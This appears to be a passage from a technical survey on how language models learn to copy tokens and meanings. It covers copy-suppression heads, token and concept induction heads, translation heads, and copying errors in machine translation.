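They followed single heads in two of Stanford's GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, the wrong name's logit was higher than the right name's in both models, by 1.475 and 1.741. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name shifted the logit difference toward the right name by 1.123 and 1.472. Replacing the output of the head that would later matter most changed the difference by only about 0.002. By the end of training, replacing that head's output shifted the difference away from the right name by 1.928 in one model and 1.506 in the other.

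The order in GPT-2 is the same as in Pythia, but the evidence is weaker. Changing the first MLP alters nearly everything the model computes about a name, so it doesn't isolate copying. The method for choosing the later head picks whichever head helps most, which could be a name mover. The attention and output measurements rule this out in Pythia, but the paper doesn't report them for GPT-2.

The evidence from OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is weaker still. At an early checkpoint, the 1-billion-parameter version had an accuracy of 0.437, and replacing the state at the second "John" improved the logit difference by only 0.045. At the end of training, the same replacement worsened the logit difference by 5.137. This matches the reversal in Pythia, but no one has identified the heads responsible.

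A more interesting parallel comes from a test of factual recall. The prompt states the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first capital again, so the model has to copy that one rather than the more recent one. Accuracy fell from 0.567 at step 512 to 0.083 at step 3,000, then rose to 0.917. A head that suppresses the wrong capital in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. On subject-verb agreement, however, a similar replacement had a small positive effect throughout training.

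### What the timing supports

The results fit the naive-copying theory well. Copying heads cause errors at the floor, a suppressing head becomes active soon afterwards, and adding that head to the early model corrects many of the errors. Dahiya and Blondin also compared larger groups of heads in the second 160M model, which has checkpoints every 50 steps. The copying group was already harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint they tested, while the suppressing group did not reliably help until step 6,000.

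Tigges and colleagues also found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia appear after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, in the same period as name-mover heads. However, their criterion was lenient, since a head needed to score only 10% on the copy-suppression ablation, and many heads in GPT-2 small that are not known for copy suppression score above 50%.

The order in which copying and copy suppression appear is a weak test. A head that corrects copying errors has nothing to correct until the model copies, so almost any error-correction theory implies that copying comes first. The overconfidence theory could allow the same order if copying makes the model overconfident.

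At the floor, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4%, far below the level at which extra confidence becomes risky. Raising its logit by 1 would increase the loss by about 0.04 nats if the name were wrong and reduce it by 0.96 if it were right. So on this task, at least, suppression does not start as a correction for near-certainty.

These sentences are also unlikely to be the reason the head forms, because even reducing the probability of "John" from 2.4% to zero would lower the loss on the right answer by just 0.024 nats. The incentive must come mainly from other texts, where copied tokens have higher probabilities. The model may be overconfident in some of those texts, so the overconfidence theory is still possible. To find out, someone would need to run the test that McDougall and colleagues proposed, using the texts where a newly formed head helps most.

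Dahiya and Blondin don't explain why copying comes first. Suppression may only become useful once the model can promote the wrong name, or the order may depend on how often each skill helps predict the training text. They point out that researchers would have to change the data or interfere with copying during training to tell these explanations apart.

Their experiments with small models show that the mix of training data alone can produce a dip. In one experiment, the right answer in 90% to 98% of the examples was to repeat the last of three symbols. In the rest, the last symbol matched the first, and the right answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on these rarer examples before they improved.

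In another experiment, the researchers mixed sentences like those of the indirect-object task into ordinary text. The dip appeared when these made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, but not at 30%. Copying may therefore come first because it is right in far more cases than it is wrong. However, the three-symbol task rewards copying in a much cruder way than real text does, and nobody has shown that its models use copying heads like those in Pythia.

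### Does a prediction trigger the head, or a repetition?

Under the strict definition, a copy-suppression head attends to a token because earlier layers already predict it. Head 8.9 might instead attend to the repeated name because it occurs twice, whether or not the model is predicting it.

Some evidence suggests that a prediction triggers copy suppression. Of the 21 copying heads in the 160M model, 12 are in layers before head 8.9, so it could read their output. Tigges and colleagues also found that the copy-suppression heads in Pythia do not use the output of the heads that steer name movers away from a particular name.

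Other evidence suggests that repetition matters. Head 8.9 puts 0.934 of its attention on the second "John" and at most 0.066 on the first, although both are the same token. A head that only looked for the predicted token would be unlikely to favour one so strongly. *Detection Without Suppression* describes the late-developing heads as S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues' name for the four heads in GPT-2 small that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Those four heads also read from the second "John", but the output of head 8.9 points directly against that name, so head 8.9 may both steer the name movers and suppress the name itself.

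Dahiya and Blondin also measured the suppressing heads' attention after replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name. Attention to the second name fell from 0.93 to 0.68 in the 160M model, from 0.34 to 0.16 in the 410M model and from 0.53 to 0.28 in the 1B model. Almost none of this effect went directly from the MLP to the heads, so other components must pass the information on. These could be copying heads or heads that detect repeats, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

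A better test would remove the copying heads' output in the finished model and check whether head 8.9 still attends to "John". McDougall and colleagues ran an equivalent test in GPT-2 small and found that the negative heads' preference for a name almost disappeared without the name movers. Dahiya and Blondin don't report this test, so it is safer to call head 8.9 a suppressing head than a copy-suppression head in the strict sense.

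Head 8.9 also lowers the wrong name, whereas heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the right one. Even if errors on sentences like these contributed to head 8.9, they can't explain why the other two formed. OpenAI never released training checkpoints for the original GPT-2, so nobody can trace those two heads directly. The Stanford versions have checkpoints, and at least one version contains a head that lowers the right name, which would be a natural one to trace next.

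## Can a model copy a meaning instead of a token?

The copying heads described so far raise the logit of a token that is already in the text. This is little help in translation, where the correct next token usually isn't in the text. To translate the French "pommes de terre", a model has to write "potatoes", whose tokens, "pot" and "atoes", don't occur in the French.

A head could in principle learn some translations token by token, with an output-value circuit that promotes "dog" when the head attends to "chien". This method doesn't work for "pommes de terre", which a tokenizer may split into "p", "ommes", "de" and "terre". The phrase literally means "apples of earth", and no single piece means "potato". A head that promoted "pot" whenever it attended to "p" or "terre" would nearly always be wrong.

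The model can translate the word if earlier layers combine its pieces. Models tend to collect the meaning of a multi-token word in the residual stream at its last token, which here is "terre". A head that attends to that position can copy the meaning, and later layers can then express it in English. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues call heads that do this "concept induction heads" and the ordinary ones "token induction heads".

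### Telling the two kinds of head apart

Both kinds of head can help predict the first token of a familiar word, so Feucht and colleagues looked at the second token to tell which kind was at work.

The researchers modified their patching test for token copying. A random sequence still appears twice, but the first time it is followed by a whole word, such as "waxwing" (split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing"), and the second time only by "w". The researchers took one head's output from just before the second "w", pasted it into a corrupted run with nothing to copy, and measured whether this raised the probability the model gave "ax" one position later.

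A head that carried only the next token would supply "w", which is already in the corrupted prompt. If "ax" becomes more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. The concept copying score is the average increase over a set $C$ of 1,024 multi-token names and terms, where $c_2$ is the second token of each:

$$\text{concept copying} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\big]$$

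The token copying score uses a set $R$ of random strings instead, and measures the increase for the very next token, $r_1$:

$$\text{token copying} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\big[P_{\text{patched}}(r_1) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r_1)\big]$$

A head could also raise the probability of "ax" by carrying a list of upcoming tokens rather than any meaning. To check this, the researchers measured the effect on the second token of a random string. In all four models they tested, the largest effect for random strings was at most a third of the largest effect for real words.

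The two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in the fourth, which means few heads are good at both. But the concept scores are tiny. Head 14.1 in Llama-2-7B had the highest by a factor of about ten, and it raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but showing that concept heads matter requires removing many of them at once.

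The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. Suppose the model is about to copy "windowpane", whose tokens are "window", "p" and "ane". Token heads attend to "window", the next token to write, while concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word. In Llama-2-7B, attention to a word's last token correlated with concept copying at 0.44, so attention predicts concept copying even less well than it predicts token copying. Some heads do both kinds of copying. Head 11.2 has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to "ane", and Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next unit, whether it is a token or a word.

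### Removing each kind of head

To find out what the heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that stopped before the tenth entry. The second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies of the words in the first. They then ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

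| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Much worse | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalizing words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after losing either its token heads or its concept heads, because it can copy them by token or by meaning. It relies on token heads to copy nonsense, which has no meaning, and on concept heads to translate, since there is no token to copy. When the French words were single tokens, removing concept heads damaged translation less, perhaps because token heads can help when one token corresponds to one word.

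The "dual route" in the paper's title comes from research on reading. Psychologists distinguish a route that turns letters into sounds from one that leads directly to a word's meaning. In 1966, John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". The patient evidently couldn't read the letters but could still reach roughly the right meaning.

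Language models without token heads make similar errors. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7B and prompted it to repeat the sentence "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". It wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B, also with token heads removed, rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

There are only a few of these striking examples, and the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because this produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. The paraphrases don't always keep the original meaning. OLMo-2-7B's version of the sentence began "I have read his lines again", although the original is about rereading the comments. Only Llama-3-8B's rewritten code did the same thing as the original.

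Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B on the word lists. The main difference was that removing concept heads also made OLMo-2 worse at copying nonsense, so the two roles probably overlap more in that model.

The result for Pythia-6.9B was less clear. Removing its concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms most, as in the other models, but removing its token heads hurt these tasks too. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may not have fully separated, since Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. OLMo-2 has public checkpoints, so someone could test this by repeating the ablations on an early one.

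Some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2 had high token copying scores at earlier training checkpoints, before they began to copy whole words. Concept copying may therefore develop from token copying, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

Concept heads also matter outside word lists. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applied a similar patching method to a task where the model must choose the right pronoun for a person. Token copying tends to repeat the most recent pronoun, which may refer to someone else. Removing a small set of concept heads caused large drops in accuracy.

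### Does the copied meaning belong to a language?

If a concept head copies a meaning, its output should be much the same for "child" and the Spanish "niño". Feucht and colleagues tested this with two prompts. In one, Llama-2-7B had to translate the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and in the other, it had to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they pasted the outputs of the top concept heads from the Spanish–Italian run into the Japanese–Chinese run, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

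The pasted outputs changed the word but not the language of the answer. The effect was strongest with outputs from about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the meaning is spread across many heads.

Function-vector heads, which carry information about what task a few-shot prompt is demonstrating, had the opposite effect. Pasting their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. However, the same procedure failed to change the output from Chinese to Italian. The two types of head also overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score was also the strongest function-vector head by a wide margin.

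Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked more closely at what concept heads extract. They added up the output-value matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B:

$$L = \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, W_V^{h}$$

Multiplying a word's vector by $L$ keeps the information these heads would normally copy from it. The researchers then did arithmetic with the results, such as taking "Athens", subtracting "Greece" and adding "China". The nearest word was the right one ("Beijing" in this example) 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unprocessed vectors. A matrix built from token heads worked better for many changes of spelling, such as using "code" and "coding" to get from "dance" to "dancing". So the two sets of heads seem to read different information from the same vector. For a few tasks, though, including comparatives, a matrix built from all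 the heads did at least as well.

### A shared space of meanings

Copying a meaning between languages is useful only if the rest of the model can interpret that meaning whichever language is in use. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) proposed that Llama-2 has a "concept space" that makes this possible. They applied the logit lens to prompts with one-word answers. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed the English word "flower" in the middle layers, and the Chinese word replaced it only in later layers.

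Wendler and colleagues think the vectors in the middle layers represent concepts, and that the model doesn't simply translate into English first. Their reason is that these vectors point mostly in directions that have little effect on any token's logit. In their account, the concepts are closer to English words than to words in other languages because English made up about 90% of the training text. The logit lens can't confirm this, since it shows only the part of a vector that resembles a token.

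Even when Llama-2 only had to repeat a word, which needs no translation, the English equivalent appeared first in most languages. The model therefore seems to process a word's meaning even when copying its tokens would be enough. This effect was weaker in Chinese, where every test word was a single token, than in languages such as Russian, where only 13% were. This is roughly what the dual-route account would predict, because a single token is easy to copy directly.

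Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea by changing the model's internal states. Suppose the vector for a word is the sum of a meaning, $z_C$, and a part that depends on the language, $z_{\ell}$. Averaging the vectors for the same concept in $k$ languages then gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

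Averaging a concept's representations across languages preserves the meaning and blurs only the information about language, if the model shares the concept between languages. If it instead stored a separate version for each language, the average would mix those versions and should be harder to translate.

The researchers averaged the vectors for a word such as "book" over prompts in five input languages, then replaced a different word's vectors in a French-to-Chinese prompt with the average. Llama-2-7B gave the inserted word's Chinese translation a higher probability than when the vectors came from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same languages didn't help, so the improvement didn't come only from removing noise. Five other models showed the same improvement.

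Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, which could account for part of the improvement. A second experiment avoids this problem. Llama-2-7B wrote English definitions of concepts averaged over prompts that contained no English, and the definitions were about as good as those it wrote for ordinary words. However, Dumas and colleagues studied only simple concepts, not words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no obvious equivalent in other languages.

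Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, asked whether a shared space can explain how well models translate sentences. They gave each language one score as a source and one as a target. These scores accounted for 93% of the variation in translation quality between language pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, and 88% in Aya-23-8B. If the model had learned each pair separately, more pairs might do unusually well or badly. This is fairly weak evidence about the mechanism, though, because separately learned pairs could also improve with more training text in each language. More directly, the heads that most influenced translation also strongly affected how grammatically the model wrote in a single language.

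### Heads that translate whole sentences

Translating a sentence also requires keeping track of which word comes next. The translating head that Olsson and colleagues found does this, so its attention jumps around when the two languages order their words differently. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found heads that map source tokens to target tokens in every model they studied. These are a small fraction of all heads, and largely the same ones are active for different language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

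Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, divided the problem differently, into writing in the right language and preserving the source's meaning. They corrupted few-shot prompts to disrupt one requirement at a time. In one version, the example translations were in a mixture of other languages. In the other, they were in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences. The researchers then used patching to identify "language heads" and "translation heads", whose normal outputs made the correct next token more likely again.

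Across 20 translation directions, only 5 to 10 heads stood out for each requirement, less than 1% of the total. When the researchers compared the top 5% of heads for each requirement, about 23% of the heads in one group were also in the other, a modest overlap but well above the 5% expected by chance.

Removing language heads amounting to 1% of all heads in Gemma-3-12B made the model mix several languages when translating out of English. Removing translation heads instead made it translate poorly and often repeat the source sentence. Copying the source therefore seems to be one fallback for a model when the signal to translate is missing.

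Lasnier and colleagues also supplied that signal artificially. They took about 1% of the heads in each group, averaged their outputs over many prompts, and added the averages to the residual stream. Gemma then translated about as well without instructions or examples as it did with an instruction. Averages from the translation heads for one language pair also worked for other pairs, except those with languages the model handles poorly, such as Wolof.

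Translation heads are closer to function-vector heads than to concept heads. An average over many sentences can't contain the meaning of any particular one, and acts more like an instruction to preserve the meaning. Other heads have to carry the meaning itself, and concept heads and token alignment heads are the natural candidates.

Lasnier and colleagues did not find Liu and colleagues' token alignment heads among the heads they identified in a small Qwen model, probably because their corrupted prompts left the final source sentence unchanged. Heads that only fetch words from that sentence therefore had nothing to restore.

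The choice of test also affects which heads appear important for translating single words. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes source heads, which attend to the word being translated, and indicator heads, which attend to cues such as the name of a language. Lasnier and colleagues classified four of that study's top five heads in Llama-2-7B as language heads, but the study's most important head had almost no effect in their own test. Scoring every head in one model on all these tests would show how much concept heads, token alignment heads and source heads overlap.

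## How do copying and translation compete as a multilingual model learns?

Multilingual models learn to copy a word's tokens before they learn to translate the word. Between these two stages, a model prompted for a translation often repeats something from the prompt instead.

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model to observe this stage in detail. The training data was 37 billion tokens of web text in nine languages. Half of it was English, and the rest was split equally among French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese. They saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens.

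The training data contains parallel text (the same sentences in two languages) only by accident, because some web pages include it. A search of samples of the training text for sentences that translate each other found rates from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish. These rates stayed steady throughout training, so a sudden increase in translations can't explain why the model began to translate when it did.

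### The translation test

The test uses 100 concepts, with a balance of common and rarer words and of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The model has to translate each of them in all 72 directions between the nine languages, which makes 7,200 questions. Another 25 concepts supply the solved examples, and each prompt shows five of these before the question:

```
English: "field" - Deutsch: "Feld"
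(four more solved examples)
English: "dance" - Deutsch: "
```

Both "Tanz" and "tanzen" count as correct, since "dance" can be a noun or a verb. In a second version of the test, called repetition, the two languages are the same, so the model only has to repeat the word.

A model can make two kinds of copying error on the translation prompt. In context copying, it repeats a word from the solved examples, such as "Feld". In source-word copying, it repeats the word it was supposed to translate, "dance".

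A simple induction head would be expected to produce context copying. The prompt ends with "Deutsch:" and an opening quotation mark, and each earlier occurrence of this sequence is followed by the answer to one of the examples. To copy "dance", the model has to attend to the word after the last "English:" instead, so it must already distinguish the question from the examples.

### From copying to translating

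| Training tokens | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Context copying peaks at 33.6% of answers |
| 7.5 billion | Source-word copying becomes more common than context copying |
| 9.5 billion | The model repeats 94.1% of words correctly in the repetition test |
| 11 billion | First correct translations that share no tokens with the source word |
| 37 billion | Training ends with 32.1% of translations correct |

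Körner and colleagues divide training into two phases at roughly 10 billion tokens. In the first phase, the model learns to copy, and its copying becomes better targeted as source-word copying replaces context copying. The same shift occurs in the repetition test, where context copying is even more common at first but disappears faster. The shift leads the model to copy the source word in both tests, which is correct for repetition but wrong for translation.

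The model learned some grammar in the six European languages before it could translate much between them. By 9.5 billion tokens, it could pick the grammatical sentence out of a pair more than 90% of the time in each language. The test is easy and mostly checks whether verbs agree with their subjects.

In the second phase, copying errors decline steadily until the end of training, while correct translations become more common. Pythia went through a similar period on the indirect-object task, where copying first caused wrong answers and the model later overcame them.

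The model translated 57.8% of the 7,200 word pairs correctly at some checkpoint, but only 32.1% at the last one. It therefore got many pairs right and later got them wrong, as one would expect if the right word and its competitors had similar scores for much of training. Some of the 57.8% may also be luck, because each pair had 200 chances to come out right.

The model was also much better at translating into English than out of it. This difference emerged around the start of the second phase and levelled off about halfway through. English made up half of the training text, so the model was trained to predict far more English words than words in any other language.

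### When copying is the right answer

Some words are the same in two languages, so copying them is a valid translation. "Ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian, and "incorrectamente" is a correct Portuguese translation of the identical Spanish word. Many other word pairs share only some of their tokens, so copying can supply part of the answer.

| Tokens shared by the two words | Share of word pairs | Results |
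|---|---|---|
| All (a copy is correct) | 4.4% | About 90% correct |
| Some | 18.5% | Learned earlier than pairs with no shared tokens, but with more source-word copying |
| None | 77.1% | First correct at about 11 billion tokens, with more context copying |

A model that always repeated the source word would score 4.4% on this test, because that share of the words has a correct translation identical to the source. The trained model gets about nine in ten of those words right, which contributes 4 percentage points to its final score of 32.1%. It also translates about 29% of the remaining words correctly, so most of its score must come from something other than copying whole words.

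Pairs that share some tokens were learned earlier and faster than pairs that share none. Shared tokens probably help, but the comparison also reflects other differences between languages. No Chinese or Japanese word in the test shares a token with a word from the seven languages that use the Latin alphabet, and these combinations make up about half of the pairs without overlap. Spanish and Portuguese share many tokens, but they are also closely related in grammar and usage. Comparing words with and without shared tokens within a single language pair would separate the effect of shared tokens from that of other language differences.

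How often the words occurred in training explains little about when the model learned to translate them. Körner and colleagues counted how often each source word and its translation appeared, and how often the two appeared within 150 characters of each other. Together, these counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first got a pair right, even though the researchers excluded pairs where copying would have been correct.

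Tokens shared between languages can also mislead the model. When asked for the French translation of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model wrote "irréparable" (irreparable) instead of "erroné". It copied the first token, "irr", and then completed it as a French word with the wrong meaning. Copying one token was enough to cause this mistake because every later token has to continue what the model has already written.

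The counts of copying errors don't include mistakes like this one. An answer counts as source-word copying only if it matches the whole source word, and "irréparable" doesn't match "irrtümlich". Copying therefore probably contributes to more errors than the counts include.

Copying errors depend heavily on the language pair. At the end of training, copies of the source word still made up about half of the errors in both directions between Spanish and Portuguese, 27% from Japanese to Chinese, and 20% from Chinese to Japanese. They were much less common between languages with different scripts, so the model evidently makes this error most often between languages where copying is most often correct.

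When a model hasn't learned a word's translation, copying the word is a sensible strategy between similar languages. Repeating an unfamiliar Spanish word is a decent guess at the Portuguese but a very poor guess at the Japanese.

Accuracy on the identical words dipped slightly early in the second phase before recovering. If translation had simply become stronger while copying stayed the same, accuracy should not have fallen, because translating and copying these words give the same answer. So the model probably began to suppress copying itself, at first even when the copy was correct. The dip is small, however, and the prompt may have contributed to it.

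### How much depends on the test

In every solved example in the prompts, the translation differs from the original word. Körner and colleagues chose such examples to encourage the model to translate, but the examples may also discourage it from copying when copying is correct. If one of the five examples had paired "ala" with "ala", the model might have copied more often, both when copying was correct and when it was not.

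The lists of accepted translations are another weak point. The researchers collected candidates from five translation systems, dictionaries and the translation service DeepL, had a language model remove unsuitable ones, and checked the results by hand. They expect that the lists still lack some correct translations, which would make the model look worse at translating than it is.

Missing translations could also inflate the number of copying errors. The language model was instructed to reject copies of the source word. Some legitimate matches, such as "ala", were kept, but others may have been rejected, in which case the test would count a correct answer as a copying error. This would matter most for Spanish and Portuguese, which have the most identical words, so the figure of one half may be somewhat too high.

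All of these results come from one training run of one model, and the run ended long before the model stopped improving. EuroLLM-1.7B, an open European model of about the same size, scores 61.1% on the same test after training on 4 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as much text. Its training data also included parallel text, so the larger amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

The boundary between the phases will not generally fall at 11 billion tokens in other models. Körner and colleagues say that different test words or training data could move it. Their training settings probably matter too. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, or 3.7 billion tokens, and a faster increase might have made both phases start earlier. The order of the phases is more likely to hold in other models, since Liu, Sun and colleagues also found that copying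 came before translation in several open models.

### Copied sentences in older translation systems

Translation systems copied their input by mistake long before anyone used general language models to translate. These earlier systems learned from millions of sentences paired with their translations. Developers collected many of the pairs from websites, where the supposed translation is sometimes just the original text.

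In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) measured how much copied sentences in the training data harm translation. They trained German-to-English systems on clean data and then added pairs in which the "English" side was a copy of the German. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

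| Copied pairs added, relative to the clean data | BLEU, neural system | BLEU, statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

With 20% added, the neural system copied 60% of the test sentences exactly. The statistical system, an older type that combines translations of short phrases, copied at most one sentence in each experiment. The neural systems were recurrent networks, so overuse of copying is not specific to transformers, which most of this research concerns.

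The neural systems learned in the reverse order from the multilingual model. Their scores rose as they learned to translate, then fell as they overfitted to the copied pairs. A model can therefore learn copying before or after translation, depending on its training data.

Which language is copied also matters. When Khayrallah and Koehn put English sentences on both sides instead, the score fell by at most 0.5. *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that copying target-language sentences even improved an English-to-German system. These copies do little harm because the input is already in the target language, so repeating it is correct. An English-to-German system can learn to copy German and translate English, but not if some English sentences in its training data are translated and others are copied.

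Even a small share of copied pairs in the training data can lead a translation model to copy. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets were mostly copies. Their English-to-French system copied more often, in 2.6% to 3.5% of its output.

The system copied more often when it searched more thoroughly for a translation. Beam search builds several candidate translations at once, word by word, and keeps the most probable ones. The copying rate was lowest when the search kept one candidate and highest when it kept 20.

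This is odd, because a better search should find better translations. The explanation is that a sentence has many correct translations but only one exact copy. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) spells out the arithmetic. Suppose 1% of the training pairs are copies, and a sentence has $N$ equally likely translations. A system that has learned its training data perfectly gives the copy a probability of 0.01 and each translation a probability of

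$$\frac{0.99}{N}$$

Suppose a system gives the copy a 1% probability and divides the other 99% equally among the possible translations. If there are more than 99 translations, the copy is the most probable single output, even though the system would translate 99% of the time if it sampled its outputs.

Ott and colleagues also found that the system gave the first word of a copy a very low probability, about equal to the rate of copies in the training data. After copying three tokens, it was almost certain to continue. A search that keeps only one candidate usually drops the copy at the first word, but a wider search may keep it long enough for it to become more probable than the translations. As with "irrtümlich", an early copied token strongly affected the rest of the answer.

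Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a case much closer to the multilingual model in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*. They started from mBART, a model that had learned to restore damaged sentences in many languages. Restoring them is mostly copying, since about 65% of the words in a damaged sentence are intact. They then trained mBART to translate from English to German and compared it with a system that started from random weights.

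| | Started from mBART | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Words copied after 100 training steps | 89% | 0% |
| Words copied at the end | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| Copied words that were wrong | 27.6% | 17.4% |
| BLEU | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Human translators copied 8.5% of the words, mostly names, so some copying is necessary. One system had to unlearn copying and the other had to learn it, and they ended up fairly close together. The system that started from mBART still made more copying errors: about 3% of all the words it wrote were wrong copies (the product of the last two rates), compared with 1.6% for the other system. Some of these copies may have been acceptable, because a copied word counted as wrong whenever it was missing from the one human translation used for comparison.

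The mBART system was nevertheless the better translator overall, so its copying was a side effect of otherwise useful training. Liu, Wang and colleagues reduced the copying by multiplying the probability of every word from the source sentence, except punctuation, by 0.7. The system still copied a name when its probability was close to 1, but when copying and translating had similar probabilities, it now usually translated. The share of copied words that were wrong fell from 27.6% to 16.8%. This is a crude form of copy suppression applied from outside the model, and it can work only because the program has a list of the source words.

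### Untranslated words in recent models

EuroLLM is useful for checking whether copying errors persist after much longer training. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested 26 of its checkpoints on nouns in eleven languages. By the second checkpoint, the model reliably repeated English words when asked to. Early in training, it also seemed to prefer copying when asked to translate, as we would expect from the smaller training run.

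If EuroLLM's checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are about 150 billion tokens apart, which is four times the length of the smaller run. EuroLLM may therefore have kept copying for far longer, which is another reason not to generalize from the smaller run's figure of 11 billion tokens.

The researchers also read the French-to-English answers and found several kinds of copying. EuroLLM repeated "coin" instead of translating it as "corner", and "course" instead of "racing". These are real errors, caused by French words that look like English words with other meanings. But it also repeated "balustrade", which is a valid English word, although the test expected "rail".

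The same study also used Dumas and colleagues' method of patching in a word's average state from other languages. For the French "tour", this changed the answer from "tour" to "tower", the expected translation. The patch raised the translation score mostly by stopping the model from copying a look-alike word. The original answer was not clearly wrong, since the French word can also mean a tour. A higher score can therefore come from less copying, without any new knowledge of words.

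It is harder to say how often instruction-following models copy. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge translations by Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model from Google. It judged 19% of the translations from English to Chinese unfaithful, about 30% of those to Russian and Japanese, and 42% of those to Arabic. These figures include empty answers and answers in some other language as well as repeated English text, so the rate of copying must be lower.

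Many of these failures seem to happen because the model doesn't start translating, not because it lacks the words. When Wu and colleagues strengthened an internal feature that was active on translation prompts, the share of unfaithful translations fell from 19% to 10% for Chinese. It also fell from 42% to 29% for Arabic, although they had found the feature using only Chinese examples. This agrees with Lasnier and colleagues' finding that a larger Gemma model often repeated the source sentence after they removed its translation heads.

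Models trained specifically for translation can fail in the same way. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) gives two examples from LLaMAX3 Alpaca, a multilingual version of Llama 3. In one, the model returned an English sentence unchanged instead of translating it into German. In the other, it copied the first half of an English sentence and then switched to Czech. The second example shows that a model that starts copying doesn't always continue to the end of the sentence, although the system that Ott and colleagues studied almost always did.

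Larger models also leave words untranslated when the task is hard enough. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages and gave models a complete grammar and dictionary in the prompt. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew. Its most frequent errors included leaving source words untranslated and choosing the wrong word from the target language.

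Both kinds of error in this test are copying errors. GPT-5 can't have learned the invented words in training, so it has to copy the right one from the prompt. The dictionary lists "rutsal" next to its translation, "bodnodfuwtad", and the model has to find the first word but write the second. When translating French, the model instead relies on what it learned in training, so these results are weak evidence of how often GPT-5 leaves French words untranslated.

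Models still have difficulty with real languages they have seen little of. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, compared 15 models on 22 language pairs and found lower translation quality for pairs without English and for languages such as Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew. If copying is a fallback for words a model doesn't know, it should be more common in these cases, but they didn't measure copying.

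Chat models can also fail without copying. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes blank answers from Gemini and GPT-4o for some low-resource languages, and refusals from Claude and GPT-4o. When asked to translate Dinka, a language of South Sudan, one model replied that it didn't know the language well enough, an option that makes copying less necessary.

Standard scores can hide the problem. COMET, a widely used measure of translation quality and one of those Qian and Scherrer used, doesn't penalize answers in the wrong language. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) notes that COMET may give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. It could also give high scores to translations that leave words in the source language. Counting the copied words and checking which of them a human translator would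 also have kept, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did in 2021, would give a much clearer figure for current models.

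## Which layers favour the copied word, and which the translation?

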